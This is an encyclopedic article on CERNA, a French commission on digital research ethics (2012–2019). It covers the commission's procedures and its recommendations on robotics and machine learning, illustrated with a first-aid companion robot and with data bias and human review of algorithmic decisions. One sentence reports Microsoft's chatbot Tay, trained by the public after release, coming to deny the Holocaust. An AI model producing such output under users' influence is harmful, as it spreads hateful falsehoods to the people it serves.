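# CERNA, the French commission on the ethics of digital research, and its reports on robotics and machine learning (2012–2019)

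## What CERNA was, how it worked and which ethics committees it asked for

CERNA was a French advisory commission on the ethics of research in digital science and technology. Its name is an acronym of the French words *commission*, *éthique* (ethics), *recherche* (research) and *numérique* (digital), with a final A for Allistene, the alliance that created it. It worked from the end of 2012 until 2019 and wrote for researchers and the public institutions that employ them. Its two main reports covered robotics (2014) and machine learning (2017). It could not forbid research, and no project needed its approval. A national pilot committee for digital ethics, CNPEN, replaced it in December 2019.

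French public research bodies founded the Allistene alliance in December 2009 to coordinate their work in digital science. CERNA's *Éthique de la recherche en robotique* (2014) lists six founding members: the CNRS, France's largest public research body; Inria, the national institute for computer science; the CEA, the atomic energy commission; the Institut Mines-Télécom, a group of engineering schools; and two conferences, the CPU for university presidents and the CDEFI for heads of engineering schools. These bodies created CERNA, which would then advise them.

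### Origins

The proposal for a commission came out of two reports written in 2009. COMETS, the ethics committee of the CNRS since 1994, took up the ethics of information technology research on its own initiative. It gave the work to eight people under the computer scientist Joseph Mariani, including a philosopher, a physicist, a mathematician and a legal scholar. Mariani (2014), in *Pour une éthique de la Recherche en Sciences et Technologies de l'Information*, counted ten meetings over a year and ten hearings, three of them with members of the group itself. The group complained that spam, large outages and problems with voting machines had surfaced only once the technology was in wide use, and that too few people had thought about such effects during the research. Its first of eight recommendations was to create a national ethics committee common to the research bodies, with members from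 the human and social sciences and from industry. It also wanted ethics training in doctoral schools and an ethics heading in the files used to assess researchers and laboratories.

Meanwhile Michel Cosnard, then head of Inria, had asked a group that included Claude Kirchner and Gilles Dowek for a report on the same questions. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist in the COMETS group, says in *L'éthique au CNRS, à l'heure du numérique* (Froidevaux, 2016) that he and his colleagues learned this only as they were finishing their own report. The two groups presented their reports together on January 11, 2010. Both groups wanted an ethics committee for digital science, and Allistene created one almost three years later. Mariani, Ganascia, Kirchner and Dowek all became members, as did the legal scholar Danièle Bourcier and the roboticist Raja Chatila, whom the COMETS group had consulted.

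### Members and missions

The first president was Max Dauchet, an emeritus professor at the University of Lille 1. In *Les informaticiens et l'éthique du numérique*, Dauchet (2014) described a commission of 19 people, eight women and eleven men, who served three-year terms renewable once. Half were technologists and half came from law, philosophy and sociology.

The robotics report lists four CERNA members from the CNRS, three from the Institut Mines-Télécom, two from Inria, and one each from the CEA and the aerospace research office ONERA. Five more taught at universities or engineering schools, one of them in Namur, Belgium. The other three worked for a science center in Aquitaine, a foundation concerned with the internet, and CNIL, the French data protection authority. Nobody on the list worked for a company, although the COMETS group had asked for members from industry.

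Several CERNA members also belonged to other ethics bodies. Bourcier and Ganascia sat on COMETS, and Ganascia became its chair in 2016. Alice René, who handled bioethics regulation at the CNRS, was a member of CCNE, the national consultative ethics committee for the life sciences and health. Kirchner followed Dauchet as president of CERNA. CCNEN's *Le Président de la République nomme Claude Kirchner à la tête du* (2025), the press release announcing his appointment as head of the present national committee for digital ethics, gives his years at CERNA as 2018 to 2020. His term therefore ran a little past the creation of CNPEN, which he also led.

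Allistene gave the commission seven missions. It was to answer ethical questions from the alliance or its member bodies, reflect on the ethics of digital research in general, and make researchers aware of the ethical side of their work. It was also to help researchers present their needs to the legislator, inform decision makers and the public about the possible consequences of research, see that students received training, and suggest research topics. Dauchet limited CERNA's scope to research and what follows directly from it, so the commission would not discuss, for example, whether Facebook was a good thing or how people ought to use it.

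### From referral to opinion

CERNA's advisory opinions (*avis*) began with a referral (*saisine*), a written question from Allistene's coordination committee or one of the member bodies. CERNA could also take up a subject itself, as the computer scientist Christine Froidevaux, a later member, explained in Université Paris-Saclay's *POLÉTHIS* (2019). By mid-2014, according to Mariani, CERNA was working on three referrals, each with its own working group: robotics, access to data for research, and anonymity in the design of digital technologies. The robotics opinion appeared in November 2014, but Froidevaux still listed anonymization as work in progress in January 2019.

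CERNA described its procedure in an annex to the robotics report. A working group combined a few CERNA members with outsiders who had complementary skills. Chatila chaired the robotics group, which had six people, five of them from CERNA, and met once or twice a month. The group heard nine witnesses, including a child psychiatrist, a specialist in private law, and a teacher from the military academy at Saint-Cyr. Industry took part through these hearings, with managers from Aldebaran Robotics and the drone maker Parrot among the witnesses.

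CERNA agreed with its witnesses to print their names but not to attribute any statement to them, so that they could talk freely. As a result, readers cannot tell whether a given point about robots and children came from the psychiatrist or from a manufacturer.

The opinion had to be that of the whole commission, so the working groups reported their progress at most of the plenary sessions, held every two months. Each group then submitted a first draft for close examination. The members amended the robotics draft and adopted it unanimously.

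Under the rules, an opinion that CERNA had adopted could be made public, but did not have to be. The presidents of CERNA and Allistene jointly controlled publication, after the alliance had been consulted. This seems to mean that Allistene's president could hold back a text addressed to Allistene's own members. The annex gives no grounds for doing so and no deadline for deciding. COMETS also advises the institution it belongs to, but Ganascia told Froidevaux without qualification that its opinions are public. CNRS's profile *Jean-Gabriel Ganascia* describes COMETS as an independent consultative body attached to the CNRS board.

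It is hard to say how much this mattered in practice. Dauchet, Mariani and Froidevaux do not mention a blocked opinion in their accounts of CERNA, but a blocked opinion would leave little trace. In its robotics report, CERNA advised the founding bodies to create committees that at least the CNRS did not have. This is some evidence that CERNA was free to say what it wanted, but it is not strong, because the advice was unlikely to embarrass anyone. Control over the choice of subject may have mattered more. A founding body could avoid a question it disliked without a veto, by not referring it to CERNA, but CERNA could protect itself against this by taking up questions on its own initiative.

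### Consultative and operational committees

In the same report, CERNA divided the work of ethics committees into two functions. A consultative ethics committee gives opinions on general questions and may also run training and discussion. An operational ethics committee works inside an institution and examines individual projects, where the institution's own responsibility is at stake. CERNA was consultative, and its rules barred it from operational questions. Its example of an operational committee was Coerle, the *Comité opérationnel d'évaluation des risques légaux et éthiques* at Inria. An Inria team planning to record volunteers talking to a robot would take its plan to Coerle, while CERNA would consider whether researchers should build robots that pass for human beings. CERNA added that most universities outside France have a single committee for both functions.

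In his conversation with Froidevaux, Ganascia distinguished both functions from the handling of misconduct. Allegations of fraud or plagiarism go to an institution's integrity officer, and neither COMETS nor an operational committee rules on them.

He also traced operational committees to the US National Institutes of Health, which wanted assurance that the projects it funded followed its ethical rules and left the checking to the institutions that housed the laboratories. European funders later adopted the same principle. After evaluators have ranked the proposals, ethics reviewers look for problems with human or animal experiments, personal data or the environment. If they find any, the project's leaders must either appoint an ethics adviser or go to an operational committee at their own institution. Dauchet noted that applicants for the European Research Council's 2013 starting grants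 had to answer 26 ethics questions, about a dozen of which could apply to digital projects.

### What CERNA asked institutions to set up

Two of the numbered recommendations (*préconisations*) in CERNA's opinions directly concern ethics committees. In GEN-2, CERNA recommended that institutions create operational ethics committees for digital science and technology. It argued that digital research, like the life sciences, often affects people and society, and that the life sciences already had such committees. It expected good practice to develop from the cases researchers brought to the committees.

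Under GEN-4, institutions should raise awareness of ethics among researchers and laboratories and support them, and researchers should, where necessary, consult the operational committee while planning and carrying out a project. CERNA did not want researchers to feel alone with ethical questions, or to see ethics as a constraint added at the end.

Other recommendations depend on these two. For instance, under IVI-2, a researcher who aims for a near-perfect resemblance between a robot and a living being should consult their institution's operational committee, which is possible only if the institution has one.

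GEN-2 is a single sentence, and CERNA did not specify who should sit on a committee, which projects it should review or how binding its opinions should be, so each institution has to decide these things itself. The committees that French institutions have since described show the main decisions involved.

One question is whether digital science gets its own committee. Coerle serves a single institute devoted to computing. The research ethics committee at Paris-Saclay began in 2015 with researchers in human-computer interaction, social robotics and human movement. Université Paris-Saclay reported that it later took in neuroscience, food research and behavioral economics. A broad committee sees more cases but may know less about software. Institutions can also share a committee. The Comité d'Éthique de la Recherche de Toulouse's *Règlement intérieur* (2024) provides for one shared by the Toulouse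 universities and schools.

Ethical review can also be hard to separate from legal requirements. Biomedical research in France must go to separate statutory committees, the CPPs, but Paris-Saclay found it hard to tell which studies in psychology and human physiology this covered. Personal data raise a similar difficulty. At the CNRS, the operational committee for the humanities and social sciences leaves legal compliance to the data protection officer and the legal department, and helps researchers judge their answers to the ethical questions.

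An institution must also choose between compulsory and voluntary review. Université Côte d'Azur (2024) tells its researchers that review is not, in principle, compulsory before a study starts. But it warns that some publishers will ask for a committee's opinion, and that a committee consulted afterwards cannot approve a study if the corrections it wants are no longer possible. Voluntary review is easier for researchers who judge the risks well, but those who notice a problem late may be unable to get approval.

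The speed of review matters under either rule. The Paris-Saclay committee meets monthly and gives each protocol to two rapporteurs, who can accept it, suggest improvements, refuse it or send it to a CPP. The committee examined about sixty protocols from early 2017 to around the start of 2019.

AgroParisTech, a school of life sciences and agronomy, set up a 15-member ethics unit in late 2016 that gives general opinions and does not review individual cases. A body of this type would not meet GEN-2.

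### Training

CERNA went further on training than on committees by writing teaching material itself. An order of May 25, 2016 made doctoral schools responsible for ensuring that every doctoral student receives training in research ethics and scientific integrity. That summer CERNA published a 24-page proposal for an introductory doctoral course. It also held theme days to raise awareness. Froidevaux counts about ten from 2015 to the start of 2019, on subjects such as algorithms, data and artificial intelligence, each with an audience of around a hundred.

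The clearest use of the proposal was in a doctoral course in Toulouse. Tessier, Viallet and colleagues (2017), in *Formation Doctorale "Éthique de la recherche et intégrité scientifique"*, cite it just after the 2016 order as part of the background to the course. Students split into two groups, each with its own dilemma. Each group lists arguments for and against the possible answers and maps them. Acting as an ethics committee, it then presents a recommendation to the other group. Later, each student writes down an ethical question about their own thesis. The course defines ethics partly as asking oneself questions *chemin faisant* ("along the way"), a phrase CERNA had used to describe its approach in 2014. This is not a coincidence, since Catherine Tessier belonged to CERNA and had worked on its robotics opinion.

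There is less trace of CERNA outside Toulouse. Pierre-Antoine Chardel, a former CERNA member, taught an 18-hour doctoral course described in Université Paris-Saclay's *Ethique en recherche* (2022). *Integrite scientifique* (2022), a set of slides from the LISIC laboratory at the Université du Littoral, refers readers to CERNA on plagiarism. Doctoral schools must by law offer training, but they can do so without CERNA's material. Sorbonne Université's doctoral school page *Training in ethics and scientific integrity*, for example, suggests online courses from Bordeaux and Lyon as one way to meet the requirement.

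### What institutions did about committees

Coerle did not result from GEN-2, because Kirchner had led it since 2012, two years before the robotics report. Kirchner was also a member of CERNA when the commission cited Coerle as an example. The Paris-Saclay committee is more likely to have resulted from GEN-2, since it began to take shape in 2015 and had computer scientists among its founders. CERNA's influence on it is still uncertain, because funders also wanted such committees. Ganascia told Froidevaux in 2016 that universities and research bodies all felt they needed operational committees to satisfy American and European funding agencies.

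Progress was slow at the CNRS, a founder of Allistene. Ganascia said in the same interview that the CNRS had begun thinking about operational committees and that this should lead to a result quickly. On February 24, 2021, more than six years after GEN-2, the scientific council of the CNRS institute for computer science was still asking for something more modest, a contact point that would direct researchers with operational problems to the right committee or document. All 21 voters backed this request in CNRS's *Recommandations résultant du séminaire « Éthique »*. The council also wanted ethics training for all research staff, places for interdisciplinary discussion, and assurance that local ethics committees were competent in digital science, with Coerle as a possible model. It suggested that committees approve whole series of similar low-risk studies at once, a practical detail missing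 from GEN-2.

Much of this repeats what CERNA asked for in 2014, and Kirchner was one of the four speakers at the seminar that led to the text. Yet the council listed COMETS, CCNE and the policy council of the ACM, the international computing society, as the existing sources of guidance. It did not mention CERNA, although the council's president, Isabelle Queinnec, had helped to write the Toulouse course.

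## Applying the 2014 recommendations to a robotics project

CERNA's November 2014 report on robotics contains 26 recommendations. Nine are general and apply to most digital research (GEN), seven concern the autonomy of robots (AUT), six the imitation of life and emotional interaction (IVI), and four the repair and augmentation of the human body (RAH). Raja Chatila's working group drafted the report in response to a referral from Allistene, which had asked how, and how far, researchers should take ethical constraints into account when they define and run a project.

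Most of the recommendations address "the researcher", but CERNA meant research communities and institutions as much as individuals. It left out industrial robots because factories had run them under strict protocols for decades. It also left out the effects of robots on the organization of work.

### What CERNA counted as a robot

CERNA defines a robot as a physical machine that collects data through sensors, interprets the data, decides on and plans actions, and carries them out in the physical world. It may also communicate or learn from experience. A driverless car meets this definition, but an automatic metro does not, because it only controls its speed along the rails and has no representation of its surroundings. CERNA also applied its recommendations to the surgical robots of the time, although it did not regard them as complete robots because the surgeon controlled them entirely.

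Because a robot must be physical, the definition leaves out software such as chatbots and stock-trading programs. It also leaves out systems that monitor patients and can only sound an alarm. CERNA argued that the ethical questions about such software are of a different kind and apply to all digital technology.

### Control, awareness and tracing

The recommendations on autonomy depend on whether the person dealing with the robot is an operator or a user. An operator is a professional trained to supervise the robot, such as a surgeon or a soldier. A user benefits from the robot without knowing how it works. Someone who buys a robot vacuum cleaner is a user, while a professional cleaner who runs a cleaning robot is an operator.

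AUT-1 concerns takeover, the transfer of control between human and robot. Researchers must work out when a human may or must take control from the robot, and when the robot may take control from the human, for example because stress or overwork has impaired an operator's judgment. They must also study whether the human can switch off the autonomous functions at all. CERNA did not say whether a robot may ever prevent the human from doing so. Chatila (2015) was firmer in *On the Ethics of Research in Robotics*, a talk at a workshop in Vienna, telling researchers always to enable human takeover and saying that robots should not make complex decisions involving judgment.

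Under AUT-2, researchers must ensure that the robot does not make decisions without the operator's knowledge. Otherwise the operator may be wrong about what state the robot is in. AUT-2 is more demanding than AUT-1 because researchers have to achieve a result, not only study a question.

AUT-3 covers two effects on operators. One is trust bias, the tendency to defer to the robot's decisions. The other is moral distancing. When a screen separates operators from a machine that can injure or kill, they may feel less responsible for what it does. Researchers only have to be aware of these effects. Both AUT-2 and AUT-3 mention only operators, although a user, such as a person living alone with a robot, could misread or over-trust it just as easily. For users, CERNA relied mainly on IVI-5, which recommends that researchers evaluate how far people trust a robot.

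AUT-6 is probably the hardest recommendation to satisfy. Researchers must analyze all the states that the human and the robot can reach together, including failures on either side. No team could do this exhaustively for a robot in an ordinary home, and CERNA acknowledged that learning and uncertain data make robots partly unpredictable.

Tracing, the subject of AUT-7, partly makes up for this. From the design stage, researchers must include tools that make it possible to explain the robot's behavior afterwards to experts, operators and users, each at their own level. If a robot passes an obstacle on the left, an engineer should be able to follow the calculation behind that choice. CERNA warned that this is not always possible, partly because there are theoretical limits on what anyone can establish about a program, and partly because results depend on imprecise data and on numerical settings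 whose effects are hard to explain. AUT-7 therefore accepts limited explanations.

### A companion robot that gives first aid

CERNA illustrated these recommendations with a companion robot that can give first aid and, to some extent, judge whether to start without being told. It considered such a robot technically feasible in 2014. It named the main recommendations that apply to the robot, and a project team can work through the rest of the list in the same way.

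GEN-7 applies first. If a project could greatly affect users' lives, researchers should discuss it with potential users and others involved, starting at the design stage. Here that would include older people, their families and emergency doctors, who may well object to the idea itself. CERNA cited a 2012 European survey in which people rated tasks for robots from 0 to 10. Having a robot mind one's children or elderly parents scored 2.0 across the European Union and 1.5 in France, while having a robot help at work scored 6.1 and 5.9. RAH-1 also applies because this is assistive robotics. The team must work with health professionals, carers and patients to follow medical ethics, and seek advice from a medical ethics committee.

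The team then decides what the robot should look and sound like. Under IVI-1, it must study whether the robot needs to resemble a living being or provoke emotions at all. First aid requires strong arms and perhaps a voice, but not a human face. If the team wants a near-perfect likeness, IVI-2 requires it to consult its institution's operational ethics committee, because such a robot may blur the boundary between living beings and artifacts. *CERNA Mission and Context* (Grinbaum, Chatila and colleagues, 2017), an English summary that the six members of the working group wrote for an IEEE robotics magazine, extends this duty to near-perfect likeness in any single channel of communication or perception. The team would therefore have to consult the committee even about a plain plastic robot if people could not tell its voice from a human one.

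Residents may also become attached to a robot that keeps them company between emergencies. The team must consider whether the robot could affect their ability to socialize (IVI-3), and draw up an evaluation protocol with specialists from several disciplines and potential users (IVI-5). If there are children in the home, the team must also consider their emotional development (IVI-4).

The greatest danger is that the robot misjudges the situation. Suppose a resident is lying on the floor and does not answer. The microphone may have missed a faint reply, or a table may block the camera. Under AUT-4, the team must evaluate and state such limits of perception. Even with good data, the resident could be in cardiac arrest, deeply asleep, or reaching under the sofa without a hearing aid in. Under AUT-5, the team must evaluate how well the software tells similar situations apart and how it handles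 uncertainty. This is crucial because chest compressions can break a healthy person's ribs, while waiting can kill someone whose heart has stopped.

A low error rate may not be enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that the robot recognizes 99% of cardiac arrests and mistakes 1% of harmless scenes for one. If one scene in 1,000 is a real arrest, then in 100,000 scenes the robot would start first aid correctly 99 times and wrongly 999 times, so about ten out of eleven interventions would be mistakes.

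As a simple safeguard for robots of this kind, CERNA suggested requiring a human to confirm certain actions before the robot performs them. But an unconscious resident cannot confirm anything, so the safeguard fails in the cases the robot was built for. A remote operator could decide instead, if the connection works. For this to help, the operator must know that the robot has gone into rescue mode (AUT-2) and must not simply approve whatever it proposes (AUT-3).

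Takeover by the resident is also difficult, because a resident who pushes the robot away may be well or may be confused after a stroke. CERNA noted that takeover depends on whether the user's body or judgment is impaired. It also wanted teams always to consider the case where the robot has detected a probable emergency and cannot reach any human, but it did not say what the robot should do then. By the standard in Chatila's talk, the robot should perhaps only call for help, since deciding to start first aid involves judgment.

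CERNA asked for thorough tracing of the switch to rescue mode, both to improve the robot and to establish who is responsible if something goes wrong. A useful record would include images and sound from before the switch, which would capture the resident's private life. Under GEN-5, the team must consider building in ways to check that the robot complies with data protection rules once it is in use. CERNA did not discuss how much to record when tracing and privacy conflict. The team must also take account of possible cyberattacks (GEN-6), which are especially dangerous if an attacker could control the robot's strong arms.

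Data has become a more pressing issue as such robots have spread. Sweatman (2026), in *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI*, reported that some US states subsidize companion robots for older people through public health care programs. Clara Xie, a doctoral student at the University of Calgary, is working with older people to study what should happen to these robots and the personal data on them after their owners die. Under GEN-7, designers would have discussed this with users before building the robots.

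Finally, the team documents the robot's capacities and limits and follows up on experience with it (GEN-8), so that everyone from the designer to the resident understands it the same way. The documentation should at least list the emergencies the robot can recognize, how often it is wrong, and what it does when nobody answers. In public, researchers should describe the robot in measured terms (GEN-9) and be careful when discussing its emotional capacities, since a robot's display of emotion is an illusion (IVI-6). A researcher who argues in the press that robots should look after the elderly must separate expert knowledge from personal opinion (GEN-1).

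### Augmented bodies and armed robots

The other three RAH recommendations concern devices that people wear or have implanted. If a device repairs the body, as a bionic arm does, researchers should preserve the wearer's control over their own actions and leave other functions intact (RAH-2). If it augments the body, they should consider how it will change the social behavior of people who have it and people who don't (RAH-4).

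RAH-3 is stricter because it requires an augmentation to be reversible, so that the person can remove the device without harm or the loss of any original function. A soldier can take off an exoskeleton, so it would normally pass. An implant that permanently rerouted healthy nerves would fail, although surgeons do reroute the nerves of an amputated limb to control a bionic arm. CERNA was aware that wearers might become so used to a device that they feared giving it up, but RAH-3 mentions only the loss of functions. In *Robots et éthique*, a talk in Toulouse, Tessier (2017) also asked how to assess such habituation and whether it could be harmful.

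CERNA also applied the autonomy recommendations to armed robots. In 2014 these were remotely operated, and the chain of command had to approve any decision to fire. CERNA wrote that it was "not impossible" that onboard software would one day make firing decisions entirely on its own. It listed risks including errors of perception and the difficulty of programming moral judgment, but added that an operator far from danger may act more calmly. By 2017 Grinbaum and colleagues considered it "very likely" that robots would share decisions with their operators, and thought operators might even delegate them entirely. This prediction is stronger, but the passage also covers unarmed surveillance robots and is not specifically about firing. CERNA's members did not call for a ban on autonomous weapons in either text.

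### Advice without fixed norms

CERNA avoided fixed norms because it expected them to become obsolete quickly. People find uses for a technology that its designers did not foresee. Grinbaum and colleagues gave the example of the car, saying that traffic jams were difficult to imagine at an early stage. They preferred to help researchers think about ethics as they work, and stressed that the recommendations do not restrict the freedom of research.

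For similar reasons, CERNA declined the part of Allistene's referral that asked it to analyze existing law and recommend changes. It replied that such recommendations would be premature at the research stage, while the uses of robots were still emerging, and would go against the non-normative spirit of its opinion. It noted that other groups were already working on the law, and advised institutions to set up their own projects with researchers and lawyers (GEN-3).

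Others did not think it was too early. In September 2014, the European research project RoboLaw proposed European accreditation for surgeons who use robots and a compensation fund to reduce manufacturers' liability risks. In *Quel statut légal pour les robots ?* (2014), an article in the French business newspaper Les Echos, the lawyer Alain Bensoussan argued that a robot is an autonomous platform no longer under its owner's direct control. The European Parliament's resolution *Règles de droit civil sur la robotique* (February 16, 2017) made recommendations to the European Commission on civil law rules for robotics. One of CERNA's missions was to help researchers present their needs to the legislator, but the report gave them little material for doing so on robotics.

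A more general objection is that much of the advice consists of questions, and nobody can check whether researchers have followed it. Under many of the recommendations, researchers only have to consider something or be aware of it, and a team can say it has done so whatever it builds. A reviewer can check some of the others, such as whether a robot has tracing tools, whether there is an evaluation protocol, and whether the team consulted a committee about a near-perfect likeness. But the report sets no threshold even for these, so a reviewer could confirm that the first-aid team had measured its false alarms and still find nothing in the report that rules out a robot whose rescues are mistaken ten times out of eleven.

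CERNA could answer that no single threshold would suit every case, because false alarms are more acceptable from a robot that only phones for help than from one that compresses chests, and that operational committees should therefore set the limits for each project. This is a good answer where such committees exist, but many institutions did not have one in 2014.

The argument from obsolescence is convincing against fixed numbers, which depend on the technology of the time. It is much weaker against procedural duties, such as publishing error rates or keeping a record of every rescue, because these would not go out of date as quickly. CERNA imposed several such duties, and its rule on reversible augmentation is effectively a norm. It could have included more procedural duties without giving up its approach.

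### Attachment to robots since 2014

Ten years later, COMETS's *The phenomenon of attachment to ‘social’ robots* (2024) returned to emotional interaction. COMETS endorsed the recommendations of CERNA and CNPEN, but its endorsement of CERNA's was not independent. Chatila and Ganascia belonged to both the CERNA and COMETS working groups. Catherine Pelachaud, one of the two rapporteurs in 2024, had testified before CERNA, and both groups consulted the child psychiatrist David Cohen.

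Unlike CERNA, COMETS counted chatbots as social robots. It observed that people have private, intimate conversations more readily with virtual robots than with physical ones. CERNA's definition therefore excluded the machines for which its questions about attachment may matter most, though those questions still apply to chatbots with little change. CERNA's outdated definition supports its view that fixed wording ages badly.

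The opinion also suggests that CERNA's advice had limited effect. COMETS found that very few institutions, learned societies or researchers had fully taken into account the ethical issues of making machines engaging. Public laboratories were studying how to imitate hesitations in speech, or use gender stereotypes, so that people would bond more strongly with machines. Recommendations IVI-1, IVI-3 and IVI-5 had covered such work on physical robots since 2014.

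COMETS said it was still difficult to draw scientifically validated conclusions about the effects of attachment. It feared dependence, manipulation and isolation, especially among children and people who are old, ill or alone, but it also thought some robots might ease loneliness or help patients take their medication. It noted that people tend to form a bond even when they know they are dealing with a machine. If so, the careful communication required by IVI-6 will not by itself prevent attachment. COMETS called for large, long-term studies in realistic conditions. CERNA had already noted in 2014 that few experiments had been done on long-term use.

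The evidence was still mixed in 2026. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, described a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The reviewers concluded that people form meaningful connections with them, but that the studies do not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction. COMETS used "attachment" more broadly, for any lasting emotional bond, so this does not contradict it. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, reported a benefit alongside the kind of social harm that IVI-3 concerns. Asian Scientist Magazine's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don’t Pretend To Be Human* (2026) gives designers a practical reason to take IVI-1, on likeness, seriously, because older users may not want companions that seem human.

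## Applying the 2017 recommendations to a machine learning project

CERNA's report on machine learning, *Éthique de la recherche en apprentissage machine*, was on the commission's website by early July 2017. Kirchner and Larrus date the English edition, *Research Ethics in Machine Learning*, to February 2018. Eight people signed the report: Laurence Devillers, Max Dauchet, Alexei Grinbaum, Gilles Dowek, Danièle Bourcier, Raja Chatila, Serge Abiteboul and Nozha Boujemaa. Chatila and Grinbaum had also worked on the robotics report. Devillers spoke on ethics in machine learning at a debate on May 23, alongside Dowek on algorithms and Abiteboul on data (Académie des sciences, 2017).

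As in 2014, most of the recommendations address "the researcher", but CERNA now used the word to include designers, engineers, developers and entrepreneurs. It also hoped that decision makers and ordinary citizens would read the report. It considered only scientifically plausible possibilities because it thought science-fiction scenarios would cause confusion.

This section relies on *L'éthique des algorithmes en santé* (Balagué, 2017), a CERNA member's slides for a workshop in Toulouse, which reproduce sixteen of the recommendations with their codes. The published wording may differ in places. The recommendations fall into six groups: data (DON), autonomy (AUT), explanation and evaluation (EXP), decisions (DEC), consent (CON) and responsibility (RES). The 2014 report also uses the codes AUT-1 and AUT-2, but with different meanings.

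### What a learning system changes

In ordinary programming, a person writes the rules. A bank's program might refuse a loan when the applicant's debts exceed 40% of their income, and the bank can quote that rule to anyone it turns down. *For a Meaningful AI*, AI for Humanity's 2018 report to the French government, called such programs explainable by definition, because a programmer set the rules in advance and can see which ones applied.

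With a learning system, the bank instead collects thousands of past loans and runs a procedure that adjusts numerical settings until the output fits those examples. The resulting system may predict repayment better than the rule did, but no single setting corresponds to a reason. Its predictions also rest on correlations, which may not be causal. Balagué's slides describe this kind of AI as learning without understanding.

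Christine Froidevaux, writing for Université Paris-Saclay, listed the difficulties CERNA saw in learning systems. Their behavior is hard to explain and sometimes hard to reproduce, and good training data are hard to choose. Responsibility is also hard to assign because these systems involve a new role, the trainer, who selects the data. The trainer may be the designer or a user. When a system keeps learning after release, the public can become its trainer, as happened with Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which denied the Holocaust, according to CNRS News.

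CERNA wrote the recommendations with the systems of its time in mind. Balagué's examples include search engines, robot vacuum cleaners and a six-month British trial of a chatbot that sorted non-urgent medical calls. Many of the recommendations suit a product that learns from its own users better than a large general model that a company trains before release.

### Data

Under DON-1, designers and trainers must look after the quality of the training data, and how they collect it, for as long as the system runs. Trainers are responsible for bias in the data. CERNA told them to check for it with measuring tools, which it said still had to be developed, so they could not yet fully verify that the data were unbiased. CERNA supported TransAlgo, an Inria platform for assessing the transparency and accountability of algorithms.

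DON-2 requires trainers to choose data that respect the diversity of cultures or user groups, but it doesn't specify whether each group's share of the data should match its share of the population. If 5% of a town's residents have a strong regional accent, the trainer of a speech recognizer could make 5% of the recordings accented to match the town, or make half of them accented to give the software more accented speech to learn from. A bad choice would lead to extra errors for those speakers, but no one would notice unless they tested the software separately on accented speech.

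Under DON-3, trainers should consider variables that can discriminate socially, such as ethnicity, sex and age, and should neither store them nor regenerate them by programming. Deleting a variable often achieves little. Inria Learning Lab explains that a model trained on biased selections can use languages, postcodes or schools as substitutes for ethnicity. Loi and Christen give the example of COMPAS, American software that scores offenders' risk of reoffending. Race was not an input, but ProPublica found that among people who did not reoffend within two years, African Americans had received higher risk scores than whites.

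CERNA may have meant the word "regenerate" to cover such substitutes. But a team cannot tell whether its model has reconstructed ethnicity unless it has data on ethnicity to compare with, and under DON-3 it should not keep any. The recommendation is also too broad for medicine, where a program that estimates the risk of breast cancer would do worse without the patient's age.

DON-4 extends the tracing recommended in the 2014 report to the learning process. The researcher must plan how to record that process and treat the records as data that raise their own ethical questions.

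None of the four mentions the people who produce the data. A year later, speakers at a French meeting on AI ethics said that developers often train translation software on the work of human translators without paying them, and that many researchers hire very badly paid workers online to label examples (Bonnet, 2018, *Compte-rendu de la 3e Journée Éthique & Intelligence Artificielle*).

### Autonomy and explanation

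AUT-1 requires researchers to ensure that a system's ability to learn does not mislead users about its current state. For example, a nurse may know from experience that a triage program is cautious about chest pain. If the program has since learned from new cases to be less cautious, relying on that experience could endanger patients. The 2014 report covered only operators on this point, so the extension to users is an improvement. CERNA did not say how to keep users from being misled, but a team could announce each change or freeze the system between tested versions. AUT-2 requires researchers who talk about the autonomy of learning systems to explain the systems' behavior without encouraging irrational interpretations.

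In EXP-1, CERNA acknowledges that performance and explainability can conflict. The researcher must weigh them according to the intended use and explain the compromise in the documentation for trainers and users. A music service can reasonably choose the more accurate opaque model. The choice is much harder for a program that detects tumors, because a doctor who cannot follow the program's reasoning is less able to catch its mistakes, while a more transparent program may miss more tumors. CERNA did not decide such cases, but a reviewer can check whether the documentation discusses them.

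EXP-2 covers methods for explaining a model. These methods are approximate, so researchers must describe their limits and keep bias out of the interpretation. Under EXP-3, researchers should help develop standards and evaluation protocols. When the data come from medicine, law, transport or energy, researchers should do this with colleagues in those fields. CERNA was much more reluctant about norms in 2014.

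### Decisions, consent and responsibility

DEC-1 applies when a system's specification includes a human decision. The researcher must make sure that no bias turns the system's output into a decision automatically, and must watch for people becoming dependent on the machine. A bank clerk who has to confirm 200 loan decisions a day may soon confirm them all. According to Banque de France (2020), one reason is that people may feel more responsible when they contradict an algorithm than when they follow it. The clerk's employer could detect the problem by putting known mistakes in the files and counting how many the clerk misses. CNIL's *Contrôle humain, décisions hybrides* (2024) also covers the opposite problem, excessive distrust of the machine, which DEC-1 does not mention.

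DEC-2 requires results that are, as far as possible, explainable to the people they concern. Tracing alone cannot provide this. As CNRS News put it, nobody will accept losing a loan because "connection 42" of a neural network had too low a value. Researchers must also help the professions that use these systems to adapt. Even a good technical explanation can leave people with a difficult decision. In an example from Balagué's slides, a woman who learns that an algorithm classifies her as at risk of breast cancer still has to decide what to do about a correlation.

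Under CON-1, the most concrete recommendation, the researcher must make it possible to use a system with or without its learning capacity, and must give users at least one overall control over the source of the data it learns from. Anyone can check whether a system lets users turn learning off. The requirement is sensible for a home assistant that adapts to its owner. A model that learned everything before release has no such learning to turn off, although its developers can still give users a say in whether their conversations train the next version. That choice doesn't help people whose writings or photographs were already in the training data.

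CON-2 repeats the duty in GEN-7 to deliberate early with the people a project may affect. CON-3 calls only for awareness that networks of learning machines may raise new questions of consent for society as well as for the individual user.

Under RES-1, the researcher must build in controls on the data, the computation and the reasoning to make it easier to establish who is responsible when something goes wrong. RES-2 requires honest and complete documentation of the known limits on attributing a decision to the source code or to the learning process. This documentation also serves as a declaration of the uses the designer considers normal. CERNA warned that a missing or late declaration could make the designer additionally responsible, and RES-2 is the only one of the sixteen recommendations that mentions a consequence for ignoring it. Courts would have to decide whether the designer is responsible,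 since an advisory commission cannot create liability.

### An illustration: the error rate that hides another

In an invented example, a team tests a program on 10,000 records. The program makes errors on 5% of the 9,000 records from one group of people and on 20% of the 1,000 records from another.

| Group | Records | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 9,000 | 450 | 5% |
| Smaller | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
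| All | 10,000 | 650 | 6.5% |

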